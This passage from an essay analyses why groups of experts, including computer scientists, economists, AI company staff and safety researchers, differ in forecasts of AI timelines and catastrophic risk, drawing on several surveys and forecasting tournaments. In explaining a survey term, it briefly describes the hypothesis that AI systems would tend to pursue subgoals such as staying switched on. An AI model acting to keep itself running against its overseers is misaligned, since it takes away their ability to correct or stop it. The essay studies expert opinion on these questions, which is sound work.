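All four professions on the panel consist largely of people who already work on AI. An economist who thinks AI is a fad is unlikely to write papers or attend conferences about it. Entry selection could therefore have moved all four groups' forecasts in the same direction, leaving no gap between them. LEAP would need many economists who study something else, such as pensions, to detect this. The standing panel of US economists supplies a few such economists, but only 60 of its members were on the list.

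The survey may also bring answers closer together. LEAP shows everyone the same background information, including past figures where they exist. When participants forecast the share of US work hours in which people would use generative AI, they saw a starting figure of 2%. A later version of the source gave a range whose midpoint was 4.1%, so computer scientists and economists both started from a number that was probably too low. The organisers acknowledge that shared information can make forecasts correlated.

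If computer scientists and economists give the same average forecast, combining the two doesn't make it more accurate, because any error is the same in both. The two groups may be right, but in an earlier tournament by the same institute, experts and superforecasters both significantly underestimated how much AI would progress by 2025, although the experts had been somewhat more optimistic.

### Differences within a profession

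Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked fewer people for much more detail. They contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121: 69 economists, 27 AI company staff and 25 policy researchers. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the "slow" scenario, an effective collaborator in the "moderate" one, and better than people at most mental and physical tasks in the "rapid" one. Participants then estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for what had happened.

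The median economist gave the slow scenario 40%, and the median among company staff and policy researchers combined was 30%. That gap is modest compared with the range within each group, since the middle half of answers ran from 17% to 60% in both. Knowing only that a participant was an economist would therefore have helped very little in predicting their forecast.

Karger and colleagues also tried to explain why forecasts vary. Many participants had given low, middle and high estimates for economic growth, so the researchers could fit a curve showing the range of outcomes each person considered possible. They then combined the curves, which is like repeatedly picking a scenario at random, then an economist, then one outcome from that economist's curve. The outcomes vary partly because each economist is unsure and partly because economists disagree.

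About 84% of the variance in economists' forecasts of US economic growth in the five years to 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty, and only 16% from disagreement between them. Almost all of that 16% was disagreement about how much the economy would grow in a given scenario. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios were contributed 0.3%.

That 0.3% probably understates how much economists disagree about the speed of AI progress. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation because they had collected full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate progress, the calculation counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Growth to 2030 is also a poor measure of AI timelines, since someone could expect human-level AI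 in 2029 and still think it will take years to affect the economy.

The calculation doesn't split the variance by profession, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If two groups have very different averages, combining them gives a wider spread than either has alone. The standard deviation of the growth forecasts for 2030 was 1.494 percentage points for economists, 1.505 for company staff and policy researchers, and 1.499 for everyone together. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore accounts for less than 1% of the total variance. By the same method, it accounts for roughly 2% of the variance in forecasts for 2050.

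### Agreement about speed, disagreement about effects

In February 2026, LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the same survey, this time with computer scientists as a separate group. Karger and colleagues report these medians:

| Group | People | Chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 | Annual growth to 2030 if rapid | Adults in the labour force in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 51 | 15% | 5.0% | 50% |
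| Economists | 54 | 20% | 3.0% | 55% |
| Company staff and policy researchers | 126 | 23% | 4.0% | 52% |

Computer scientists thought rapid progress slightly less likely than economists did. If enthusiasm drew people into computer science and economists were natural sceptics, we would expect the opposite. The difference is small compared with the range of views within each group, so it may be due to chance.

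The professions differ more over what rapid progress would do. Computer scientists expected economic growth of 5% a year, with the middle half of their answers between 3.5% and 9.3%. Economists expected 3%, with the middle half between 2.8% and 4.8%. Computer scientists also expected more people to leave the labour force, which now includes about 62% of US adults.

It makes sense that a profession matters most on the questions closest to its training. Economists in Karger's sample often wrote that new technologies take decades to raise productivity, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They may know something that computer scientists don't, or they may have a habit of thought that would mislead them if AI spread much faster than electricity did. Either would make economists resemble one another and differ from computer scientists.

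In the February survey, LEAP's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, while the median economist in Karger's sample gave it 10%. That gap is larger than the one between LEAP's economists and its computer scientists. Karger and colleagues suggest that the two surveys may have reached different kinds of economist, or that opinions had shifted, since many of their participants answered months earlier. In either case, survey estimates of what economists think about AI depend on which economists responded and when.

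### Company leaders and the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, compared the panel's forecasts with public statements by heads of AI companies. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single person by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years.

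These four people do the same job, but their dates range from 2025 to 2035. All of those dates are earlier than the panel's median date for AGI, which was 2050 when LEAP asked in spring 2026.

Forecasts about work also differ widely. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, but the panel's median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030. That is less than the 6.8% growth that past trends would suggest, so the panel did expect AI to have some effect.

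One LEAP question comes closer to the leaders' claims about AI's abilities. The average expert predicted that 23% of LEAP's panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched the state of AI. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected its paper after titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a forecast of how many people will choose an answer is not the same as the probability that the answer is right.

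The probability an expert gives an outcome can differ from their best forecast of how many panel members will choose it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's best forecast of the vote for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is 13 percentage points above the expert's own probability.

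Few panelists probably did this arithmetic. The question ran to more than three pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question people were answering. This matters less for comparing professions, since everyone read the same text, but it makes the 23% a poor measure of how far the panel disagrees with the company leaders.

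The gap between the leaders and the panel is still too large and too consistent to come from one badly worded question. Part of it may arise because the leaders chose when to speak and which predictions to make, while the panelists answered questions written by others and could win money for accuracy. The leaders' incentives and inside knowledge may account for the rest. LEAP can't show which of these matters most, and it includes too few employees of the leading companies to show whether they agree with their leaders.

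### Experts and the public

Experts generally expect faster progress than the public does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the public predicted less progress than experts on 71% of forecasts and more on 21%. On the rest, the difference was not statistically significant. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public.

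With 1,400 members of the public, a test can detect much smaller differences than it can between two professions, so these percentages don't show how large the gap is. On LEAP's figures, a randomly chosen expert expects more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, averaged over all the forecasts. If the two groups had the same opinions, the figure would be 50%, so their views differ but overlap a great deal.

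Knowledge of AI could explain the difference, and so could an interest in AI that led people to study it. General forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain it, since members of the public who were better at forecasting were no closer to the experts' views. The organisers had earlier forecasts from 832 members of the public, on subjects such as the weather and share prices, and used these to divide them into a more accurate half and a less accurate half. The more accurate half predicted less AI progress than the other half on 28% of questions and more on 22%. The two halves were indistinguishable on the rest.

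### Who answered Anthropic's staff survey

Sacher and colleagues found a far larger gap over a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of the Anthropic staff who answered, 91% expected one, compared with 39% of US adults. Only about a quarter of the company's staff answered. People excited about AI's future may have been more likely to respond, and the busiest researchers may have ignored the survey.

However, participation bias can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If the company had 5,000 employees and only 39% of them expected such a discovery, the same share as among US adults, that would be 1,950 people. About 1,214 of the 1,334 who answered expected it, so only about 20% of the others could have. It is hard to believe that the employees who answered differed that much from colleagues in the same offices who didn't. If 70% of those who didn't answer expected the discovery, the company-wide figure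 would be 76%, still almost twice the public's.

The comparison can't show that working at Anthropic causes the difference, because its staff also differ from US adults in education, age, income, where they live and how much they use AI. A better test would be to ask the same question of software engineers at Anthropic, at another AI company and at a bank. If the bank's engineers gave much the same answers as Anthropic's, the employer would matter little.

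Their employer may also have influenced employees' answers to this question. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems by 2027 with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The question about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was close to that official forecast but allowed three more years. Some employees had presumably helped to form the company's view, and others may have picked it up at work.

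### Employer, place and community

Opinions about AI could be strongly clustered even if professions don't differ on average. Suppose half the members of every profession belong to a school of thought that expects human-level AI around 2030, and the other half belong to one that expects it around 2060. Every profession would have the same average forecast, but you could closely predict someone's timeline from their school.

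LEAP's categories could easily hide a pattern like this. Its policy group includes staff from AI Now, which concentrates on the harm that AI and the companies behind it already do, and from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risk of human extinction. LEAP also counts anyone from Epoch AI as a policy researcher, though several colleagues there developed an unusual view of their own.

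Place may affect forecasts more than profession does. In ESPAI, the forecasts of researchers who had studied in Asia differed from those of other researchers by 11 years. The contrast between the two conference audiences of 2011 suggests that community probably matters too. There are no comparable data for cities, so the impression that people in San Francisco expect AI especially soon is based on anecdotes.

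When LEAP's organisers reduced the weight of people with ties to effective altruism from 28% to about 12%, the results barely moved. This is only weak evidence that such people hold the same views as other experts, because even if their forecasts differed from everyone else's by half a standard deviation, the reweighting would have moved the panel's average by only 0.08 standard deviations. The organisers also doubled the weight of staff at the top laboratories. If these staff and people with ties to effective altruism both expect AI unusually soon, the two adjustments would have partly cancelled out.

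It is better to group experts by their forecasts than by their job titles. LEAP's organisers plan to look for "schools of thought", which they define as clusters of people who answer many questions in similar ways. They would then read the forecasters' written reasons and look for short-term questions on which the schools disagree, so that events can show fairly soon which school is forecasting more accurately.

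To explain any clusters they find, the organisers would also have to check whether employer, city, funding or reading predicts which school a person belongs to, because sorting people by their answers always produces groups with different answers. They already have some data that could help, since they asked each person to recommend two experts that person expected to agree with and two that person expected to disagree with. If the pairs who expected to agree do give similar forecasts, even when one is an economist and the other a computer scientist, then the people an expert talks to are a better guide to that expert's timeline than the expert's profession.

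## Why people who study AI risk report more of it

The professions on LEAP's panel give nearly the same forecasts of how fast AI will progress. Estimates of how dangerous it will be vary far more, by a factor of ten or more between some groups. People who study the danger professionally tend to give the highest estimates. They may have noticed something that others missed, or they may have chosen the subject because they were already worried.

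### Worry as a reason to take the job

Beliefs about how dangerous AI is should influence people's choice of field more than beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive. Someone who thinks AI poses no serious danger has almost no reason to spend a career making it safer, while someone who thinks human-level AI is sixty years away can still have a happy career in machine learning. In the earlier worked example of entry selection, the bias was proportional to the correlation between people's beliefs and their inclination to enter the field. That correlation could easily be low for timelines in a computer science department and high for risk in an AI safety institute.

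Experience also does less to correct beliefs about risk than beliefs about timelines. People who expected too much of AI by 2020 had learned by then that they were wrong. But nobody has yet seen human-level AI turn out well or badly, so someone who starts out too worried or too relaxed about it can work for a decade without seeing anything that plainly contradicts their view. More of the initial bias should therefore remain.

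Among AI researchers who don't work on safety, selection may lower estimates of risk. A person who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to help build it, so the people who do build it are probably less worried than equally well-informed people who chose other work. Surveys of AI safety researchers could therefore overstate the danger, and surveys of other AI researchers could understate it.

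### Filtered arguments

People who find the case for AI risk unconvincing usually work on something else. They rarely spend years writing rebuttals, while some people who are convinced spend their careers refining the case and answering objections. A newcomer who reads everything on the subject may therefore find more and better arguments on the worried side, whichever side is right.

Suppose there are twenty equally strong considerations, ten suggesting that AI will cause a catastrophe and ten suggesting that it won't. Each one multiplies or divides the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, so someone who knew all twenty would end up where they started. Now suppose the people who are worried have found nine of their ten, while the few people working on the other side have found only three. A careful reader who starts at 5% will multiply the odds by 1.5 a net six times and end up at about 37%. Even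 if the reader weighs every known argument correctly, this estimate is too high because seven of the ten considerations against catastrophe are missing, compared with only one of the ten for it.

Religious belief provides a parallel. Many more people work full-time defending Christianity than refuting it, so a believer can look up a prepared answer to almost any common objection, and may sincerely conclude that the critics haven't studied the arguments. Most unbelievers couldn't win a debate with such a believer, but they don't take this as evidence that God exists. Similarly, someone who specialises in AI risk has heard most newcomers' objections before and can answer them one at a time. The specialist may win every conversation without ever facing the best case the newcomers could have built together.

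Sceptics use this point mainly against very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. They also have other reasons for doubt:

- The early arguments about AI risk came from people imagining systems quite unlike today's, and it isn't clear which of their concepts still apply.
- An argument that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous doesn't show that the systems of the next decade will be. The dangers might first appear in milder forms that people can deal with.
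- Catastrophe may require several things to go wrong in turn, which makes it less likely than any one of them.
- People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. Taking people away from their usual friends makes them more receptive to new ideas, including false ones.

Someone could accept all of this and still put the risk at 10%. The sceptics are arguing against near-certainty, and many of them agree that the problem deserves serious work.

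There are good replies to parts of this case. Defenders of true theories also have better-prepared arguments than their opponents. Biologists, for example, can answer creationists' objections at length because they know more. So filtering is a reason to put less trust in how one-sided the arguments look, but it doesn't show that the other side is right. Some people also have strong motives to produce rebuttals. AI companies could afford the best possible case that their products are safe, and an academic can build a reputation by refuting a famous thesis. If strong rebuttals were easy to find, someone would probably have found them by now. Sceptics can answer that companies have usually found it cheaper to ignore the arguments.

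Counting the steps to catastrophe can also mislead in both directions. If a route to catastrophe requires six steps that each have a 70% chance, its probability is only 12%. But a second, independent route with the same probability would raise the total to 22%, and people who break a problem into steps easily forget the other routes.

Filtering seems a good reason to distrust an estimate of 90% that rests mainly on written arguments. It is a weaker reason to distrust an estimate of 5% or 10%, because people who have hardly encountered those arguments give similar estimates.

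### Thought and worry among AI researchers

The 2023 ESPAI asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist one day and to estimate the chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 9%. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought "very little" or "a little".

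They also warn that this is hard to interpret. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but some people think a lot about AI's impacts *because* they are concerned.

The 71% is probably a mistake, though. Elsewhere in the paper, the median chance given to extremely bad outcomes is 5% in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group gave more than 10%. The figure doesn't fit the results for the whole sample either. Of the 2,704 people who answered, 38%, or about 1,030, gave at least a 10% chance. If the 71% were right, the two groups would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 people who had thought "a moderate amount".

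The most likely explanation is that two numbers in the table are swapped. It gives 41% as the share of the more thoughtful group who put more than 10% on an extremely good outcome, although that group's median for such an outcome was 15%. If the 41% belongs to bad outcomes and the 71% to good ones, both medians make sense, and about 37% of the people who had thought a moderate amount would have given a bad outcome at least 10%, which is between the shares for the other two groups. This is an inference from the other published figures, but it is hard to see how the table could be correct as it stands.

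Swapping the numbers shrinks the gap in worry from 37 percentage points to 7. The group that had thought more about the subject would also be slightly more likely than the others to take an extremely good outcome seriously, by 71% to 68%. If it were mainly frightened people who thought about the subject, we would expect this group to be less hopeful than the others, and it isn't.

People who have thought more about the subject are still somewhat more worried. The survey also asked directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", meaning that people lose control of their future for good. The median estimate was 9% among those who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little or very little. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more, and either could easily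 produce a difference of that size.

AI Impacts uses the second of those medians to defend the survey's best-known result, the median of 5% among all respondents. Because the two medians are the same, leaving out everyone with a strong interest in the subject wouldn't change the result. People who barely remember thinking about AI's dangers are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because of them, so it is very hard to argue that worried volunteers produced the 5%.

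Sceptics may still have stayed away. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that people's opinions could explain about 10% of the refusals, though it considers that unlikely. Suppose 10% of non-responders would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and the rest would have answered like the people who responded. The median for all invitees would then be the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5%. It would fall below 5% only if about one in six non-responders were sceptics of this kind, which seems unlikely but not absurd.

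The result also can't show that 5% is a good estimate. A person who has hardly considered human extinction may write "5%" to mean "probably not, but I can't exclude it". Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI (extinction or a comparable disaster) differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but even a small part of that effect would change the estimate more than any plausible bias in who answered.

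Researchers who had spent twenty years or more in their field were slightly less worried. Of this group, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Perhaps they have seen earlier fears prove unfounded. Or perhaps they chose AI when hardly anyone discussed its dangers, whereas newer researchers entered the field when those dangers were already a common topic.

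### The tournament and the long argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Grace and colleagues give the participants' median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
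|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

People who worked on existential risk in general gave the highest estimate, and those chosen for their forecasting records gave the lowest. We would expect this order if worry drew people into the field. The organisers' recruitment of experts probably strengthened the effect. They approached organisations that work on existential risk as well as university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

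But recruitment probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because ordinary AI researchers aren't much closer to the superforecasters. In ESPAI, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years at 5%, about thirteen times the superforecasters' median for extinction alone. Including disempowerment should raise the figure somewhat, but probably not by that much. The experts on nuclear and biological risk hadn't chosen their careers because of AI, and their median was still five times that of the superforecasters. However, they had chosen to work on catastrophes, so they may be more inclined than most people to expect one.

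Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned their records on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where the correct forecast is usually that nothing dramatic will happen. The habit of predicting this could mislead them about a new technology. The differences among the experts are also uncertain, since there were only 15 general existential-risk experts and the AI experts' interval slightly overlaps the superforecasters'.

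The participants had months to persuade each other, but their estimates of the risk from AI barely converged. In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued, and looked for near-term events that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still about 170 times higher, down from 250 times at the start.

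If the sceptics had never heard the best arguments for worry, eight weeks should have changed their views much more. So filtered arguments don't seem to explain most of the disagreement between these 22 people, although arguments that nobody has yet developed couldn't have persuaded anyone. The organisers had also picked participants who disagreed strongly, and such people are probably harder to persuade than most.

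The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40% when asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore seems to be about how quickly AI will become powerful and how well people will adapt. A biased timeline can also bias someone's estimate of risk, even if they have no unusual fear of AI.

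### Familiarity with safety ideas

Another possibility is that unworried experts don't know the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and asked how well they knew several terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

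People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (correlation −0.23). The contrast was larger for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

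A correlation of −0.23 is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence would account for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. Much of that could come from a handful of AI safety researchers, who know their field's vocabulary. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. If about 90 people answered, the seven scored two points higher than the rest on familiarity, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3, the difference between the seven and everyone else would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.16.

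Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so they had probably read much the same material. Only about 10% of people who were emailed the survey responded, and Field acknowledges that those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

The survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one on AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If people are unworried because they haven't heard the arguments, the warnings should have made them more concerned. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the passages had any effect. This is only weak evidence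 against the idea that unfamiliarity makes people sceptical, because five minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a field. The result agrees with the eight-week study, where far more exposure also changed opinions little.

The survey's most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. Sceptics could argue that not knowing how these systems work might explain why some people are worried, if unfamiliarity with safety research explains why others aren't. A likelier explanation for both patterns is that people learn the vocabulary of the subjects they already care about.

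### When worried people leave

Selection continues after people take the job. In autumn 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and David Robinson left OpenAI, both over safety concerns. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave such companies. If many do, the people who remain will be less worried on average, even if none of them has changed their mind.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. Of these, 800 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 150 put it at 20% and 50 put it at 60%, which gives an average of 10%. Then 30 people from each of the two more worried groups resign. The average among the 940 who stay is

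(800 × 5% + 120 × 20% + 20 × 60%) / 940 = 8.1%.

The share who put the risk at 20% or more falls from 20% to 15%, but the median stays at 5%, so reporting only the median would hide the change.

Suppose the 60 leavers, whose average is 40%, all join a safety institute where 100 people average 30%. The institute's average rises to about 34%. The gap between the two workplaces has grown from 20 percentage points to 26 only because 60 people changed jobs, but an outsider might think that the company's staff had become complacent and the institute's more alarmed.

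Resignations also affect what the public hears. A researcher who leaves over safety may make the news, but one who leaves for better pay usually won't, and neither will a worried researcher who stays. Two departures from companies with thousands of employees are therefore weak evidence of how common such worries are inside. Giving up a well-paid job suggests that a person is sincere, but whether they are right depends on what they saw there, which is a better reason to listen to them than the resignation.

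### Reasons to play the danger down

People who work at AI companies have several reasons to understate how risky they believe AI is. Many own shares that would lose value if customers, investors or regulators became alarmed. A remark that the company's product might kill people could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Former employees may have signed agreements not to criticise the company. Current employees need the goodwill of colleagues who would rather not hear that their work is dangerous.

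An anonymous survey removes some of these pressures, but not the ones that affect what people believe. It is hard to go to work every day thinking that the work endangers everyone, and easier to decide that the risk is small or that somebody less careful would build the same thing anyway. Someone can reach either conclusion honestly, and either may be correct, but a person whose salary depends on it is likely to accept it on weaker evidence.

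Scientific habits can have a similar effect outside the companies. Researchers learn not to make dramatic claims without data, and there are no data on human extinction. A careful scientist may therefore treat the subject as speculation and either give a very low probability or avoid the question. This caution suits a journal article, but safety decisions have to account for unproven risks, as a doctor does when testing a mole that might be cancerous.

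People also take their cue from one another. If everyone in a department looks calm while waiting to see whether anyone else is alarmed, they may all conclude there is nothing to worry about. There is a hint of this in ESPAI, where 55% of the 671 respondents whom Grace and colleagues asked thought that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher who expects colleagues to think so has good reason to keep quiet. Yet most respondents to the same survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so AI researchers may be more worried in private than their conversations suggest.

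Other pressures make people exaggerate the risk. A safety organisation raises money from donors who think the danger is large, and its staff would be out of work if the danger turned out to be small. Academics can build a reputation by studying a new hazard. Even a company may gain from warning that its technology is dangerously powerful, because investors who hear the warning also hear that the technology is powerful.

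The available surveys can't show which pressures are stronger. In ESPAI, respondents in industry and academia gave the same median estimate of 5%, both for extremely bad outcomes and for extinction. If company pay and loyalty greatly reduced people's estimates, the industry figure should have been lower. But "industry" includes many firms that aren't trying to build human-level AI, and some people join the leading companies because they are worried and want to make the technology safer, which would hide the effect. In Field's survey, industry staff agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27, but the survey seems to have included only 14 industry staff, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

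A better test would be to survey a company's researchers anonymously while they work there, and again after they have left and sold their shares. A general rise in their risk estimates would suggest that the job had been keeping the estimates low. The survey would need to include people who left for ordinary reasons, such as a move to another city, because those who resign over safety were already worried, and many go on to work with people who are even more worried.

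## Were the early-dated groups biased or better informed?

A group may expect human-level AI early because of who joined it, or because its members know more than other people. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but the two explanations imply different records on forecasts that have already come due. People who joined because they tend to expect too much too soon should also overestimate progress over the next year or two. People who know more should make more accurate forecasts than other groups, whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

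### What short-term forecasts can show

A record of short-term forecasts can reveal a large bias but not a moderate one. In the earlier worked example, entry selection made the field's estimate 15% too short (34 years instead of 40). With the same proportional bias, the field's experts would expect an event that is twelve months away to happen in about ten, and a handful of forecasts could not reveal an error that small.

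Someone can also forecast next year well and 2050 badly, because long-range forecasts depend on how the forecaster interprets this year's results. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. They could agree about how quickly AI's scores will rise on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Erdil expects it much later than Lifland does because he doubts that the scores measure progress towards it, so benchmark results alone can't settle their disagreement.

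The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, there was almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

Most of the forecasts that people can now check also come from the same few years, when language models improved very quickly. A group that always expects fast progress would look accurate over those years even if it were no better informed than others.

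### Researchers who publish on AI

In the first ESPAI round, in 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compared their median dates with what happened. Six milestones had arrived earlier than expected and six were late. (Alexander's table shows eight late ones if misses of a year or less count.) Only one result, AI's continued failure to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. This record doesn't suggest that AI researchers expect progress too soon.

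The 2022 respondents answered the same questions and did much worse. By the time Alexander checked, nine milestones had happened, all before the median forecast date. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three had happened before the survey began. For example, AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

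No milestone could have been late by 2023, because every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later. The count of nine early milestones and none late is therefore less one-sided than it sounds. But nine is still more than expected. Even if the respondents had given all 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2023, only about three should have arrived.

One of the nine milestones was writing Python code for simple algorithms. 80,000 Hours says that the 2022 respondents expected this in about 2027 and the 2023 respondents in 2025, though AI could perhaps do it in 2023 and certainly by 2024. Alexander gives the 2022 forecast as 2025 and judges that AI reached the milestone in 2021. In both accounts, the researchers' forecasts were too late. The dates may differ because the two sources combined the survey answers differently, and because it takes some judgement to decide when AI has met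 a description like this.

Alexander suggests that many respondents had no date in mind and named a number of years that sounded reasonable: a few for an easy task, five to ten for a harder one, about fifty for a very hard one. If they had done only this, their dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas fixed dates wouldn't have moved at all. The median milestone moved three years. People with this habit will predict dates that are too early when progress is slow and too late when it is fast, regardless of why they entered the field. The good record from 2016 may therefore be partly luck.

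The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to manage tasks also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2. So published researchers' forecasts were not too early, but the researchers were not especially well informed either.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The 2022 tournament allows a direct comparison between domain experts, who generally expected faster progress in AI, and superforecasters. By 2025 four of its AI questions had known answers. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

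| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer on every question, as we would expect if they knew more about AI.

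But experts again expected more progress than superforecasters did on the tournament's climate technology questions, and there the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

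Experts in both fields therefore tended to predict rapid progress, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Selection could easily cause this tendency, since people tend to join a technical field when they expect a lot from it. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The experts' better record on AI is weaker evidence of special knowledge than the table alone suggests, but it is even weaker evidence that they expected AI too early.

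### A hard coding test

LEAP's experts made a similar error more recently. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, even if later problem sets are harder.

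A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set behind that score had only 15 problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so a few lucky solutions could have made a large difference. A score of 33% on so few problems is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Even 15% is slightly above the forecast, so the experts were probably too cautious, but perhaps by less than it appears from the headline figures.

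The same thing nearly happened again in spring 2026, when panelists forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The survey measured a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast, and other models had more than seven months left to pass the other two forecasts.

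### Two Millennium Prize Problems

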